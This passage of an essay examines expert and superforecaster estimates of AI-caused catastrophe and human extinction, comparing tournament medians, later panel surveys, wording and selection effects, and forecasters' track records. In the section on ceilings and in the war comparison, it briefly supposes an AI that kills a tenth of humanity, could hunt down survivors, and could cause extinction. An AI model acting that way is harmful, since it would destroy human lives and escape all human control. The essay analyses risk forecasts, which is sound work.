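They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, with the second probability divided by the first in the last column:

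| Group and date | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

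The experts thought extinction by 2100 was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, mostly because they thought an AI catastrophe was more likely. The two groups differed much less about how bad a catastrophe would be if one happened. The superforecasters' figures imply an 18 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe this century would end in extinction, and the experts' imply 25 per cent.

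Both shares are well above the figure for war. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve, only about 5 per cent of wars that killed a tenth of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down survivors. The superforecasters' other answers fit this explanation. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they gave a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a ratio of only 11 per cent.

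The ratio rises with the date in both groups, perhaps because forecasters expected later systems to be more capable.

### From forecasts to a ceiling

These ratios are only a rough guide to how high the forecasters thought the ceiling was, and are closer to a minimum than an estimate. An AI able to kill everyone might stop after killing a tenth of humanity because it had got what it wanted. Someone who expects 18 per cent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction must think, luck aside, that the AI could cause extinction in at least 18 per cent of them, but they could consistently think it could do so in all of them.

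Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 10 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 10 per cent. The medians are 10 and 0.9 per cent, which suggests that 9 per cent of catastrophes would end in extinction. But the forecasters' individual ratios are 90, 1 and 50 per cent, so the median ratio is 50 per cent. It would be better to calculate each forecaster's ratio first and then take the median.

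The estimates also varied widely around the medians. Excluding the seven people who said extinction by AI was impossible, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

### What people think now

The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The institute has since started a regular survey, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as a monthly collection of forecasts from 339 experts. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe on the same scale as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures:

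| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow future, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The experts evidently think more capable AI makes a huge disaster more likely, but not necessarily because it could do more damage. Many explained that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt.

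The published results don't include a probability of extinction, so we can't update the tournament's ratio. The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62 per cent, which is 12 to 62 times the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by the same date.

That is a surprisingly small gap, since a tenth of humanity is 16 million times as many people as 50. If the pattern for wars held over this whole range, the larger disaster would be tens of thousands of times rarer. The experts may believe that AI disasters have a much fatter tail than wars, or they may find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart.

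AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a wider range of AI researchers about the worst outcomes. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, used answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts asked the same question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

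These figures are higher than the tournament's partly because the question also covers humans permanently losing power without anyone dying. The answers are evidence that many researchers take the most severe harms seriously, but we can't separate those who fear extinction from those who fear losing control.

### Different questions, different answers

The word "catastrophe" causes a similar problem because studies define it differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. They thought each kind had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even if people took practical steps to reduce it. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, a catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. A million deaths is less than an eight-hundredth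 of what the tournament required, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable, although this one sounds much more alarming.

Even the same question can get very different answers depending on its wording. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.

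Organisers can also make mistakes about wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had treated predictions of what panellists would later say as direct predictions of AI progress.

Who answers also matters. AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and got replies from about a tenth of them, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this in the 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but within each group, those who replied could still hold different opinions from those who didn't. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

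The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard is an extreme case of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent before the speakers began. Selection probably affected the tournament as well. About 42 per cent of its experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

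### No one to mark the answers

These forecasts are harder to trust because the forecasters' record on AI so far is poor. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have also had to revise their expectations. Their date for a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task became 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

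The superforecasters now seem to expect faster progress than they did in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2028 as their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, two years earlier than the experts' median. Their low estimates of extinction in 2022 may therefore have depended partly on expecting slower progress. But being wrong about mathematics doesn't mean they were wrong about extinction by the same amount, because an AI could win every mathematics competition and still be unable to find people on remote islands.

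The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, so they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has ever had that kind of feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Anyone able to check such a forecast will see that humanity has survived, which is consistent with both an estimate of 0.38 per cent and one of 3 per cent.

Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers gives them a reason to think carefully, but it can't replace feedback. If everyone shares the same mistaken belief, the person who repeats it most closely scores best. The experts and superforecasters discussed the question for months and could see each other's arguments, but their estimates of the risk of extinction still differed by a factor of eight.
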